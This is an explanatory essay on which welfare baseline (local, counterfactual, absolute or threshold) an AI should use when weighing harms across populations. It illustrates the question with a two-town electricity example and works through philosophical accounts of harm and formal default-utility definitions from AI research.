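# Whose welfare baseline should an AI use when it weighs harms across populations?

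## What is a welfare baseline, and why does the choice of one matter?

A welfare baseline is the level of welfare against which someone judges whether a change or condition is a harm or a benefit. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. People within a single community tend to use similar baselines and seldom need to state them. The choice becomes hard to avoid when one decision affects populations that live very differently, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly make or inform such decisions.

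Suppose an AI manages the electricity supply of two towns with 1,000 households each. Northside is used to having power for 24 hours a day and Southside for 6. A fault at the power station forces the AI to take two hours a day from every household in one of the towns. Measured from what each town is used to, the two cuts are equally harmful, at least in hours, because either town would end up two hours short of normal. Measured from a common minimum of, say, 8 hours, a cut in Northside would harm nobody, because its households would still have 22 hours, but a cut in Southside would increase its existing shortfall from two hours to four.

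The two baselines disagree even when there is no fault. On an ordinary day, nobody in either town falls below what they are used to, but all 1,000 Southside households fall below the common 8-hour minimum. If the AI moved two hours a day from Northside to Southside, everyone would reach that minimum, but 1,000 Northside households would be harmed relative to what they are used to.

Northside's 24 hours and Southside's 6 are *local baselines*, set by what a given population has, expects or regards as normal. The 8-hour minimum is an *absolute standard*, one level for every population, whatever its members expect. A *counterfactual baseline* is the level a person would have had if the act or event in question had not happened. If a storm would have left Northside with 20 hours and the AI reroutes power so that it gets 22, Northside is two hours above its counterfactual baseline and two hours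 below its local one. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson base a definition of harm for AI on this sort of comparison, with the outcome of a default action as the baseline.

Electricity regulators already face a version of the two-town problem. Nigeria's regulator, NERC, sorts customers into service bands. Band A customers should receive at least 20 hours a day, and Templars' *The Path to Cost Reflective Tariffs in NESI* (2020), a law firm's summary, gives the minimum for Bands B to E as 16, 12, 8 and 4 hours. After gas shortages and vandalism cut generation in February and March 2026, NERC ordered compensation for Band A customers whose supply had fallen short, according to Arise News' *NERC Orders Discos to Compensate Band A Customers Over Power Shortfalls* (2026). NERC's *EEDC MYTO May 2026* (2026), a tariff order for one distribution company, required compensation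 on Band A lines that had averaged more than 18 hours but less than 20. A Band A household with 19 hours therefore had a claim, while a Band E household with Southside's 6 hours would have none, because its minimum is only 4. Tariffs depend on the band, so the order enforces a bargain as well as an expectation, and the bargain is a reason for compensation that has little to do with welfare.

Local baselines can also move. Under NERC's *EKEDP MYTO May 2026* (2026), the order for another company, a Band A line that misses its committed level of supply for seven consecutive days drops automatically to the level it has been getting. The regulator then measures service against that lower level.

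The World Bank's energy programme, ESMAP, developed an absolute scale called the Multi-Tier Framework, which grades access to energy in six tiers. The table in Energypedia's *Global Tracking Framework for Measuring Energy Access* requires at least 4 hours of electricity a day for Tiers 1 and 2, 8 for Tier 3, 16 for Tier 4 and 23 for Tier 5. On hours alone, Southside is in Tier 2 and Northside in Tier 5. ESMAP's *The Multi-Tier Framework for Energy Access* reports that researchers have applied the framework in 29 surveys across 27 countries. To get a baseline from this common scale, somebody still has to choose the tier below which a household counts as harmed.

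### Welfare, baselines and weights

Anyone who thinks the AI should spare Southside may be relying on one of three different judgements, which discussions of harm often conflate.

- What welfare consists of, that is, what makes a life go well for the person living it. An hour of light might matter because it is pleasant, because the household wants it, or because a child can read by it.
- The baseline from which harm is counted. Southside's 6 hours are normal by local expectations and two hours short of the common minimum.
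- The weight that each person's welfare receives. An equal gain in welfare might count for the same in both towns, or for more in Southside because its people are worse off.

All three arguments can favour Southside at once, so they are easy to confuse. But if Southside had 9 hours and the cut were one hour, the household would stay at or above the common minimum. The baseline argument would then no longer apply, while the other two might be as strong as before.

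The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their duration and intensity, which has the awkward result that a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would, if it lived long enough, be better off than a human who lives eighty full years. Robert Nozick raised a different objection by imagining an experience machine that would give its user any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just to feel as if they are doing them.

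Desire theories avoid that difficulty, since the person on the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one. They also suited economists, who could infer preferences from choices and measure their satisfaction in money. But people choose from what they know. In the encyclopedia's example, an orphan raised from early childhood to be a monk may now leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life. He chooses to stay, though one of the other lives might well have been better for him. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, but an AI cannot observe those.

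On an objective list theory, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this élitist, and some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, on which these things benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a related measure, *capabilities*, which are a person's real opportunities to do or be something, such as to move freely or be nourished. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, he did so because people differ in how well they can turn resources into such achievements. A person with a disability, for example, may get less out of the same resources through no fault of their own.

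A theory of welfare can favor one baseline over another without settling the choice. If a Southside family stopped expecting light after dark long ago, a dark evening may cause it little distress and frustrate few of its wishes, in which case a hedonist and a desire theorist will both record a small loss. Someone who counts the opportunity to read in the evening will record the same loss in Southside as in Northside.

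How much weight to give each person's welfare is a separate question. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes utilitarians as impartial in the sense that the same amount of welfare counts equally whoever enjoys it. Prioritarians give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, whoever they are. The maximin rule ranks outcomes only by the position of the worst-off person. A utilitarian and a prioritarian could agree on what each household gains from an hour of electricity and still divide the hours differently.

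### Ranking outcomes without a baseline

A *welfarist objective* ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the individuals in them. According to Bramble's encyclopedia entry *Welfarism*, the underlying view is that how individuals are faring fully determines which possible worlds are better than others. The best-known welfarist objective is the utilitarian one, which adds up everybody's welfare and can do without a baseline for harm.

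Write uᵢ(x) for the welfare of person i in outcome x. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by the total

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

Now give each person a baseline bᵢ, as high or as low as you like, and count only the distance from it:

(u₁(x) − b₁) + … + (uₙ(x) − bₙ) = W(x) − (b₁ + … + bₙ).

If the same people exist in every outcome, the amount subtracted on the right is the same for each, so the ranking cannot change. Northside's high expectations and Southside's low ones therefore do not affect it. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this property invariance with respect to individual changes of origin. It means the observer can move each person's zero point separately without changing the ranking, provided that the units stay comparable. Maximin lacks the property because finding out who is worst off requires comparing people's levels of welfare, but it does not need a line between harm and benefit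 either.

Some rules depend on a starting point. John Nash's bargaining rule multiplies people's gains over a status quo instead of adding up their welfare. Suppose outcome A gives two people welfare levels of 10 and 4, and outcome B gives them 7 and 6. The totals are 14 and 13, so a utilitarian prefers A wherever the two people started. If both started from 0, Nash's products are 40 for A and 42 for B, so his rule prefers B. If the first person started from 6 instead, the products are 16 and 6, and the rule prefers A because that person's higher starting point shifts the ranking in their favour.

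Minimising harm differs from maximising welfare, as an example in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows. Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and she has $30 in her wallet. The waiter does best if she tips all $30. But if $20 is the level below which a tip counts as harmful, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, and a harm-minimiser has no reason to prefer $30 to $20. The choice of baseline affects the result because the calculation counts only shortfalls below it. This baseline also depends on local custom. In a country where nobody tips, it would be zero, and Alice could leave nothing without harming anyone.

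### Where baselines enter all the same

Having an AI maximise welfare does not clearly remove the need to choose a baseline. Few people want an AI that only maximises a total, and the figures in that total may already depend on baselines.

The choice of baseline matters most obviously for rules against doing harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a familiar case in which five patients will die without transplants and a healthy passer-by, Billy, has all the organs they need. Adding up welfare favours seizing him. If the baseline is everyone's current state of health, seizing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, which is the answer most people want. The same kind of baseline would protect Northside, because moving hours of electricity to Southside would harm Northside's households, while leaving Southside with 6 hours would harm nobody. Perhaps a household's electricity deserves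 something like the protection that a person's organs do, but that needs a separate argument, which a definition of harm does not provide. In their earlier *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern let the level below which an outcome can count as harmful depend on context, so a designer could set it locally or universally.

A measure of welfare can also contain a baseline. Suppose the AI measures each household's welfare by its reported satisfaction. An unexpected outage may lower satisfaction more than one people have planned around, so the same hour without power can register as a larger loss in Northside, where expectations are higher. The arithmetic above doesn't remove this effect, because it cancels only a constant subtracted from every outcome, and disappointment arises only in outcomes that fall short of expectations. An AI with a purely welfarist objective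 would then favour Northside, even though nobody had told it to use a local baseline.

The data an AI uses to learn what people value can have a similar effect. Developers commonly train models on human preferences, for example by having people rank a model's answers. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces these methods to the economists' assumption that satisfying preferences is a suitable proxy for welfare, and notes that people may have adapted their preferences to constrained circumstances. If Southside's residents ask for little because they have never had much, an AI that infers welfare from their requests will rate their needs as low. Prices raise a related problem. A poor household may offer less than a rich one for an hour of electricity because it has less money, even if the hour would do it more good.

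### Where AI systems already face the question

In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five large language models (LLMs) whether a user in each of 193 countries should accept various sums for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They estimated the payment at which each model's advice switched from refusing to accepting. Across the five models, this payment averaged $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. For two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the answers.

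This looks like a local baseline, but it could also reflect purchasing power. A dollar buys more in a poor country, so $7.50 there may make up for as much lost welfare as $12.20 does in a rich one. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the money was worth to the people who received it. He et al. take no position on which treatment is right and write that there is no consensus on what fairness requires here.

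The choice of baseline can reverse a recommendation about care. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can stay on a medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that would cure her, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing her. If the baseline is full health, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of only p, so surgery is less harmful. If she has taken the medication for years and the baseline is the 0.5 she is used to, the medication does no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medication is less harmful, even though her prospects are the same. An AI that used the second method to allocate treatment across countries would find less harm in leaving people ill where they are used to illness, and an AI that allocated aid this way would find little wrong in Southside.

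Severity ratings raise the same problem less visibly. The European Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act, which Beckers and colleagues quote, tied a system's high-risk classification to the severity and probability of the possible harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists considerations for weighing potential harms, among them severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions. Assessing counterfactual impact requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The list does not specify the level of welfare below which a person counts as harmed, so it leaves open whether a day with 6 hours of electricity is a serious deprivation or, for someone in Southside, an ordinary day.

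## Compared with what is a person harmed?

Most definitions of harm compare a person's welfare with their welfare in some other situation, but philosophers disagree about which one. It could be the person's past, or what would have happened otherwise. Some philosophers reject such comparisons and ask whether the person is now in a bad condition, or below a line that everyone should be above. These approaches give the same answer in ordinary cases, such as a punch in the face, but differ in stranger cases and in disputes about whole populations.

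### Worse off than before

The simplest comparison is with the past. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman states this as the simple temporal account, under which an act harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than before. The account is appealing because it doesn't require guessing what might have happened. A meter can record how many hours of electricity a town had last month, but not how many it would have had under another schedule. Where circumstances have been stable, people are also used to past conditions, so the temporal account gives the same results for Northside and Southside as their local baselines.

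Immerman's counterexample to the temporal account is a patient whose disease makes him feel worse and worse. His doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline without stopping it. He is worse off after the treatment than before, so on that account the doctor harmed him, although she plainly helped. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Immerman concludes that a good baseline has to hold constant whatever the act did not bring about.

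We could instead say that an act harms a person only if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. The doctor then did no harm, since the disease caused the decline. But suppose you push a pedestrian out of the path of a car and she skins her knee. The push caused her to be worse off than she was a moment earlier, though it may well have saved her life. Some still defend the historical baseline, and *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) includes one in its causal account of harming.

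The temporal account also misses harms done by preventing people's lives from improving. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) discusses someone who stops an ambulance from reaching a patient. The patient may be no worse off than just before, yet most people would say that this person harmed him. Similarly, a company that blocked a new power line to Southside would leave the town as it was, so on the temporal account it would not have harmed the residents.

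### Worse off than otherwise

The counterfactual account gives the right answer in all of these cases. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) formulates it as the view that an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. That world is the situation most like the actual one, apart from the event and whatever depends on it. Without treatment the patient would have declined faster, and without the push the car would have hit the pedestrian, so neither act was a harm. Stopping the ambulance was a harm, because someone would have been better off if it had not been stopped.

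One objection to the counterfactual account is that it counts some omissions as harms. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy with them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because failing to benefit someone is not the same as harming them.

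Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, at least if Batman would otherwise have given him the gift. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by depriving him of a benefit, and did so only by changing Batman's mind. Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin, so it harmed him too. Hanna suspects that people resist this because they tend to call an act harmful only when it also seems wrong. He denies that every failure to benefit is a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where he never considered it, and Robin gets no car there either.

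This defence makes harm depend on how firmly somebody had planned to help. If the AI had scheduled two extra hours a day for Southside and then cancelled them, the cancellation would harm the town. If nobody had ever considered giving Southside more, it would be hard to identify an event that harmed it. A population that everyone has always ignored may therefore have the weakest complaint, which is an uncomfortable result when comparing harms between rich and poor places.

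Pre-emption, where one bad event prevents another, is a different problem for the counterfactual account. Rabenberg (2015), in another paper titled *Harm*, imagines that Jim breaks someone's arm, but that if he had not, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The victim is no worse off than he would have been otherwise, so the account implies that the break did not harm him. Rabenberg thinks such cases refute the account. Hanna replies by distinguishing *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect, from overall harm. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna says the heart attack harmed Batman in some respects but perhaps not overall, since he was about to die anyway.

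That is fairly convincing when a heart attack does the harm, but less so when a person does. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagined a basketball coach who chokes a man in a rage. The coach has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered his victim. The counterfactual account counts the choking as a benefit, and a worse assault by a more violent man could count as one too. Hanna therefore proposes a separate rule for free acts, which compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type. The agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. The coach's most fundamental intention was to hurt his victim, so Hanna's rule compares the choking with a world where he does not try to. Immerman instead compares the act with the agent's doing nothing to the person at all. He thinks a baseline should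 be neutral, containing neither a harm nor a benefit from the agent.

The problem could easily arise in the two towns. If the AI's fallback setting were to black out Southside completely, any smaller power cut would look like a benefit. Anyone who formally defines harm for an AI has to deal with this when choosing a default action or a default utility, the number below which an outcome can count as harmful.

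### In a bad state

Some philosophers think harm should not be defined by comparison. According to Rabenberg, Seana Shiffrin defines a harm as a condition so foreign or opposed to a person that it clashes substantially with their will or leaves a severe gulf between their will and the condition. She is partly motivated by a worry about redistribution. If any loss is a harm, then taking undeserved goods from the rich to make people more equal always harms the rich. In her view, a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm. Rabenberg thinks redistribution does harm those who lose by it, though the harm may be justified.

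A definition of harm based on the will works poorly for people who want very little. Rabenberg describes a man so depressed that he has no wishes. Breaking his arm would not set back his will, but it would surely harm him. Southside may be a similar case. If its residents have come to accept 6 hours of power, their condition may not conflict with their wills, and their low expectations then count against them even though nobody has compared their situation with anything.

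Elizabeth Harman's account avoids this because it doesn't refer to the person's will. On her view, to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state. Rabenberg suggests that one could develop such a view by listing the components of welfare, such as bodily health and friendship, and giving each an "acceptability threshold" below which a person is in a bad state. He adds that the threshold might differ from person to person, and reports T. M. Scanlon's suggestion that a person is harmed when they are worse off in some respect than it would be *normal* for them to be. Scanlon meant "normal" in an evaluative sense, but if a designer defined it by local averages, the baseline would again be local.

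This approach gives an odd answer when someone loses a great deal but stays above the line. A genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence has suffered a large loss, yet she is not badly off for intelligence. The approach also has trouble with people who gain but remain below the line. In Rabenberg's example, a magician gives a man who has lost his right arm a new one, which often goes numb and hurts when he raises it. On Harman's account, the magician harmed the man by causing him to have a bad arm. Harman has an answer for simpler cases, where a benefactor prevents a worse state without causing the bad one, but the defective arm is a new state that the magician did cause.

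Rabenberg concludes that whether someone has suffered a harm depends partly on how their condition came about. This matters for any AI that measures harm only by results. If such an AI raised Southside's supply from 6 hours to 7 and then counted everyone below 8 as harmed by its action, it would count people it had helped as people it had harmed.

### Below a threshold of needs or rights

Threshold accounts use a more definite standard than a bad state. Lukas Meyer, who writes about duties to future generations, holds that an act can harm people by causing their quality of life to fall below a specified threshold, whatever their lives would have been like otherwise. The threshold may be defined by people's rights or by their needs.

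McLeod and colleagues work out a version based on needs. By an *absolute* need they mean one that its bearer has no power to give up, such as the need for food, which a hunger striker still has. On their definition, an agent harms someone if and only if the agent's conduct does one of two things:

- It causes or prolongs damage to the person that removes, suspends or diminishes a power to meet their needs, or stops them from developing one.
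- It causes or prolongs conditions around the person that interfere with the development or full exercise of those powers. For human beings, this includes interference with their capacity to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life.

The definition applies to all living things. A zoo harms a jaguar by preventing it from hunting, even though the jaguar may eat more regularly there than in the wild. Offending someone is usually not a harm, because hurt feelings need not reduce anyone's power to meet their needs. The best argument for such a threshold is that it gives people the same protection whatever they are used to or ask for. A child in Southside needs clean water and medical care as much as a child in Northside does, and whether 6 hours of electricity are enough to run the pumps and the clinic is a factual question.

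Losses above the threshold are the hard cases for this definition. It would not count the billionaire's loss of a thousand dollars as harm, nor Northside's loss of two hours if 22 were enough for everything its people need. McLeod and colleagues can reply that harming people is only one way of wronging them, and they give vandalism of property as an example of another. That reply covers theft and broken contracts, but it means that someone who wants an AI to respect Northside's existing supply will need another principle besides the rule against harm.

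McLeod and colleagues say that failing to enable someone to meet their needs does not in itself cause them any of these harms. Southside's households may therefore count as deprived under a common minimum of 8 hours, but this does not establish that the AI, the power company or Northside has harmed them.

### Norcross's case against any fixed baseline

In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from the trouble with the counterfactual account. Eggleston (2025) sets out Norcross's argument in *Some Acts Really Harm* and then tries to answer it.

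Norcross imagines a machine with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If the agent presses nothing, a victim will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, 98 reduces it a little more, and so on down to 0, which prevents it entirely. The agent presses 99. If she had done nothing, or been somewhere else, the victim would have suffered slightly more, so by either comparison she benefited him. Norcross finds that absurd, since she could just as easily have pressed 0 and spared him all the pain.

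Norcross concludes that the basic moral facts are comparisons, such as that an act left someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. "This act harmed that person" is not a basic moral fact. When people say "harm", they mean that the act left someone worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation determines which alternative that is. Norcross imagines that his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. "The will harmed him" can be true in a conversation about his plans to invest the whole estate, and "the will benefited him" can be true in a conversation about how he treated his father.

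Eggleston objects that nobody uses "harm" this way. If Norcross were right, a person could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called that act a harm, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harm." Competent speakers know that "I" and "here" refer to different things in different conversations, but they do not treat "harm" that way.

Eggleston also accepts the result that Norcross finds absurd. He argues that pressing 99 was a tiny benefit and that the agent was still a monster for choosing it. He supports this with a reversed case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and each button would reduce it, from very slightly at 99 to completely at 0. Angela presses 99. It would be strange to say that she benefited Vincent because she could have left him with no pleasure, when she only took a little away. Eggleston concludes that the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had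 been inactive or absent.

Norcross (2025) responds in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that comparing an act with the agent's inactivity can give a different answer from comparing it with her absence. Suppose that if the agent had not been there, someone else would have taken over the buttons and pressed 0. By pressing 99, the agent benefited the victim compared with her inactivity but harmed him compared with her absence. Norcross also offers "polite" and "sacrilegious" as words whose standards people once thought universal and now widely recognise as dependent on context. He adds that if pressing 99 can be a benefit without being any less wicked, the label has no moral importance.

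That last point is powerful if acts should be judged only by how their outcomes compare. It has less force for someone who wants a rule against harming people, because nobody can follow that rule until its baseline is set. Letting the conversation set the baseline seems a poor approach for an AI that talks to both towns. Northside's residents would naturally compare their supply with the 24 hours they have always had, and Southside's might compare theirs with an equal share of 15 hours. Each town could then truthfully say that the AI had harmed it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong similarly objected that reasonable people disagree about which alternatives are appropriate. Norcross answers that the speaker and the listener may then simply mean different things. That may be right about language, but the AI would still have to decide who gets the power.

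### Does the global economic order harm the poor?

Philosophers disagree over the same baselines when they ask whether the global economic order harms the world's poor. Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that it does. He wrote that rich countries impose trade rules that favour themselves, and that the international system gives people an incentive to seize power by letting any regime that controls a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. Pogge wanted to show that the rich violate the duty not to harm, because even people who deny any strong duty to help the poor accept that one, so his argument depends heavily on what counts as harm.

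Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, tested Pogge's claim against three baselines. The record looks very good by the historical baseline. About 75% of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day (adjusted for prices) in 1820, compared with slightly more than 20% when Risse wrote. Between 1950 and 1999, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 years to 64, and infant mortality worldwide fell from 156 deaths per thousand births to 54.

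Risse's second baseline is the world as it would have been without European conquest, and he thinks nobody can know what that world would have been like. African societies might have used their resources to build prosperous states, or wars might have prevented this. The third is an imagined state of nature in which resources are fairly distributed. Risse says a comparison with it could show that things are not as they should be, but could not show who is to blame. He concludes that only the historical baseline is usable, and that by this measure the global order has benefited the poor.

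In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge replies that he uses a fourth baseline, a just global order. He holds that the rich harm the poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under such an order. Because people disagree about justice, he requires only that institutions be designed to fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He asks readers to imagine a world with today's distribution of wealth whose inhabitants have only just come into existence. The powerful take 80% of the global product and leave billions without secure access to basic necessities, although taking 79% would leave enough for everyone. Pogge thinks nobody would defend this arrangement, and that adding a history to it does not make it any better.

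Pogge illustrates the point with American slavery. Even if the proportion of slaves in the population had been shrinking by 1845, their nutrition had improved and brutal treatment had declined, their claim to be free would have been no weaker. Risse had anticipated a similar objection about racial segregation after abolition. He replied that segregation gave some members of a single society an inferior status, and that the people responsible were identifiable. Pogge responds that the world now has shared institutions too, and an identifiable elite that shapes them. He grants that no law assigns the poor an inferior status, but argues that improving conditions would not justify slavery even under a rule that applied to everyone, such as enslavement for unpaid debts. The parallel seems to show that progress cannot excuse an injustice, but it does not show that the global order is unjust.

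The historical baseline also requires a choice between counting the number of poor people and counting their share of the population. Pogge calculates from World Bank figures that 2,497 million people lived on less than $2 a day in 1987 and 2,505 million in 2004, while their share of the world's population fell from 50% to 39%. Risse thinks the share matters more, though he admits he has no conclusive argument for this.

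Patten objects in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* that Pogge's baseline contains a demanding theory of justice. On one of the two readings he distinguishes, a just order requires only fair rules for trade and finance. The idea of harm is then modest, but a lot of poverty would remain. Patten imagines someone claiming that fair rules would prevent 16 million of the 18 million deaths that poverty causes each year. He finds that incredible, because governments often neglect their own poor even when international rules favour them.

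The baseline might instead require an outcome in which nobody falls needlessly below a minimum. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade under symmetrical rules while some people in Poor are destitute. Rich could lift everyone above the minimum by keeping its own markets open while letting Poor protect its industries. By this baseline, Rich harms Poor by insisting on equal rules. But Patten asks why the blame should fall on Rich if the wealthy citizens of Poor could achieve the same result through domestic reforms. He argues that Pogge has relabelled what most people would call a duty to help as a duty not to harm. A libertarian who rejects the duty to help has no reason to accept it under the new label.

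Pogge responds to the worry that his theory is too demanding by arguing that nearly everyone thinks justice requires more than his minimal standard, and that small reforms would prevent most severe poverty. This shows that the standard is modest, but it does not fully answer Patten, whose complaint is about who has to meet it and why. Pogge's argument also depends on the claims that the rich are responsible for poverty because they impose the rules that foreseeably reproduce it, and that different rules would avoid much of that poverty. Risse and Patten both doubt that international rules matter that much compared with domestic institutions and policies.

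The two sides would still disagree about baselines even if they agreed about all of that. Suppose Southside had 2 hours of electricity a day ten years ago and has 6 now, under a schedule that Northside's representatives wrote. Measured against the historical baseline, every household in Southside has gained four hours a day. Suppose also that people have a right to 8 hours where the grid can provide them, and that it could if Northside gave up two of its 24. Measured against the rights baseline, the same schedule harms every household there by two hours a day. More accurate meters would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept the readings.

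## How do formal definitions of harm for AI set the baseline?

A programmer who wants an AI to minimise harm has to write a definite baseline into the code. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed formal definitions of harm for this purpose. Beckers and colleagues measure harm relative to a *default utility*. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson measure it relative to a *default action*, something the AI could have done instead. Whoever applies either definition has to supply the default.

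### Measuring harm from a default utility

Beckers and colleagues set out their definition most fully in an expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* from 2026. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables (whether the AI cuts Southside's power, whether the clinic has light) with equations for how each depends on the others. The modeller then gives every possible outcome a utility and chooses the default utility, d. Suppose an act led to outcome o, and an alternative act would have led to outcome o′. The harm to a person is then

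max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where u(o) is the person's utility in the actual outcome and u(o′) their utility in the alternative one. The inner part takes whichever is lower, the default or the alternative, and subtracts what the person actually got. A negative result counts as zero. If there were several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure that any of them gives.

An act therefore harms someone only if they end up below the default and an alternative would have been better for them. In the tipping example, a tip's utility is its dollar value divided by 100, so the customary $20 gives a default d of 0.2. Suppose Alice now has only $5 and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves all $5, the waiter ends up well below the default, but she has not harmed him, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 rather than 0.19, the full distance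 from the customary tip, because $5 was the most she could have left.

The formula applies only if the act caused the outcome. The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. This test fails in cases of pre-emption, where another cause would soon have produced the same outcome, such as the heart attack that kills Batman just before a cannonball would have. Beckers and colleagues use a test, developed by Halpern, that lets the modeller hold some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, an AI that blacks out Southside a minute before a faulty breaker would have done so still causes the blackout.

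Richens and colleagues object that this test counts too many things as causes. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he does not. The officer stays put and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved the soldier whatever he did. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. That seems wrong, but the problem is in the account of causation, and choosing a different default would not fix it.

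### Where the default comes from

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give no general rule for choosing the default d, and instead set it case by case, usually by what is customary or expected. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, they consider a case in which Batman keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. They set Robin's default at having no clubs, because nothing in the story suggests that he is "entitled to expect" any, so Batman does not harm him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season, they think the default could plausibly include the clubs, and keeping them would then be a harm.

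"Entitled to expect" combines a prediction with a moral claim. Robin the caddy can predict that he will get clubs, and his years of service may also give him a claim to them. Southside's residents, by contrast, have no reason to predict 12 hours of electricity a day, but they may still have a claim to it. If the modeller sets the default d by prediction alone, it will be higher for people who have always been treated generously than for people who have always been neglected.

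In an example about choosing between a stabilising drug and a risky operation, Beckers and colleagues first set the default utility d at 1, full health, which they consider reasonable if the patient finds any departure from normal health unacceptable. They then lower it to 0.5, the utility of staying on the drug, because she "has gotten used to" the treatment.

This second step builds adaptation into the measure of harm. The patient is no healthier than before, but staying ill no longer counts as a harm because she has adjusted to it. If her health fell to 0.4 and she got used to that too, the same reasoning would lower d again. An AI that tracked her over the years would record a small harm at each decline and none once she had adjusted. How far people adapt is an empirical question, but the formula would give this result even if they adapted completely.

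Beckers and colleagues lower the default to express the sensible idea that a person should not risk a terrible outcome when a good enough one is certain. But they could have expressed this through the utilities. If death had a utility of −100 instead of 0, a 1% risk of death would make the operation the more harmful choice even with the default d at full health. The AI would then recommend the drug without treating the illness as harmless.

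Other AI researchers have adopted the same kind of default. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Its appendix includes the default-utility definition and describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in a given scenario. The paper presents the definition as only a starting point, but a developer who followed that description literally would give the AI a local baseline.

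### The definition applied to two towns

Suppose the fault at the power station is now worse, and the AI must cut 6 hours of electricity a day from every household in either Northside or Southside. Suppose also that a household's utility equals its hours of electricity. The first two rows of the table give the harm per household from each cut. The third row covers an ordinary day when the AI could raise Southside from 6 hours to 12 by moving 6 hours from Northside, but doesn't.

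| What the AI does | Harm with local defaults (24 and 6) | Harm with a common default of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts Northside from 24 hours to 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Cuts Southside from 6 hours to 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaves Southside at 6 when it could have 12 | 0 | 6 |

With local defaults, the Northside cut gives min(24, 24) − 18 = 6 and the Southside cut gives min(6, 6) − 0 = 6. An AI that only minimised harm would therefore be indifferent between taking a quarter of Northside's power and taking all of Southside's. With a common default of 12, the Northside cut gives min(12, 24) − 18 = −6, which counts as zero, so the AI would cut Northside. The Southside cut still does 6 units of harm, not 12, because Southside could have had at most 6 hours during the shortage.

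The tie between the two cuts depends on treating every hour as equally valuable. The first few hours of electricity probably matter more, since a household will use them for what it needs most. If utility were the square root of hours, the Northside cut would do about 0.66 units of harm and the Southside cut about 2.45, even with local defaults. In the third row, however, a Southside household with 6 hours is at its local default, so the formula gives zero harm whatever utility function the modeller chooses. A better utility function can change how an AI with local defaults weighs new losses, but it cannot make the AI count an existing deprivation as a harm.

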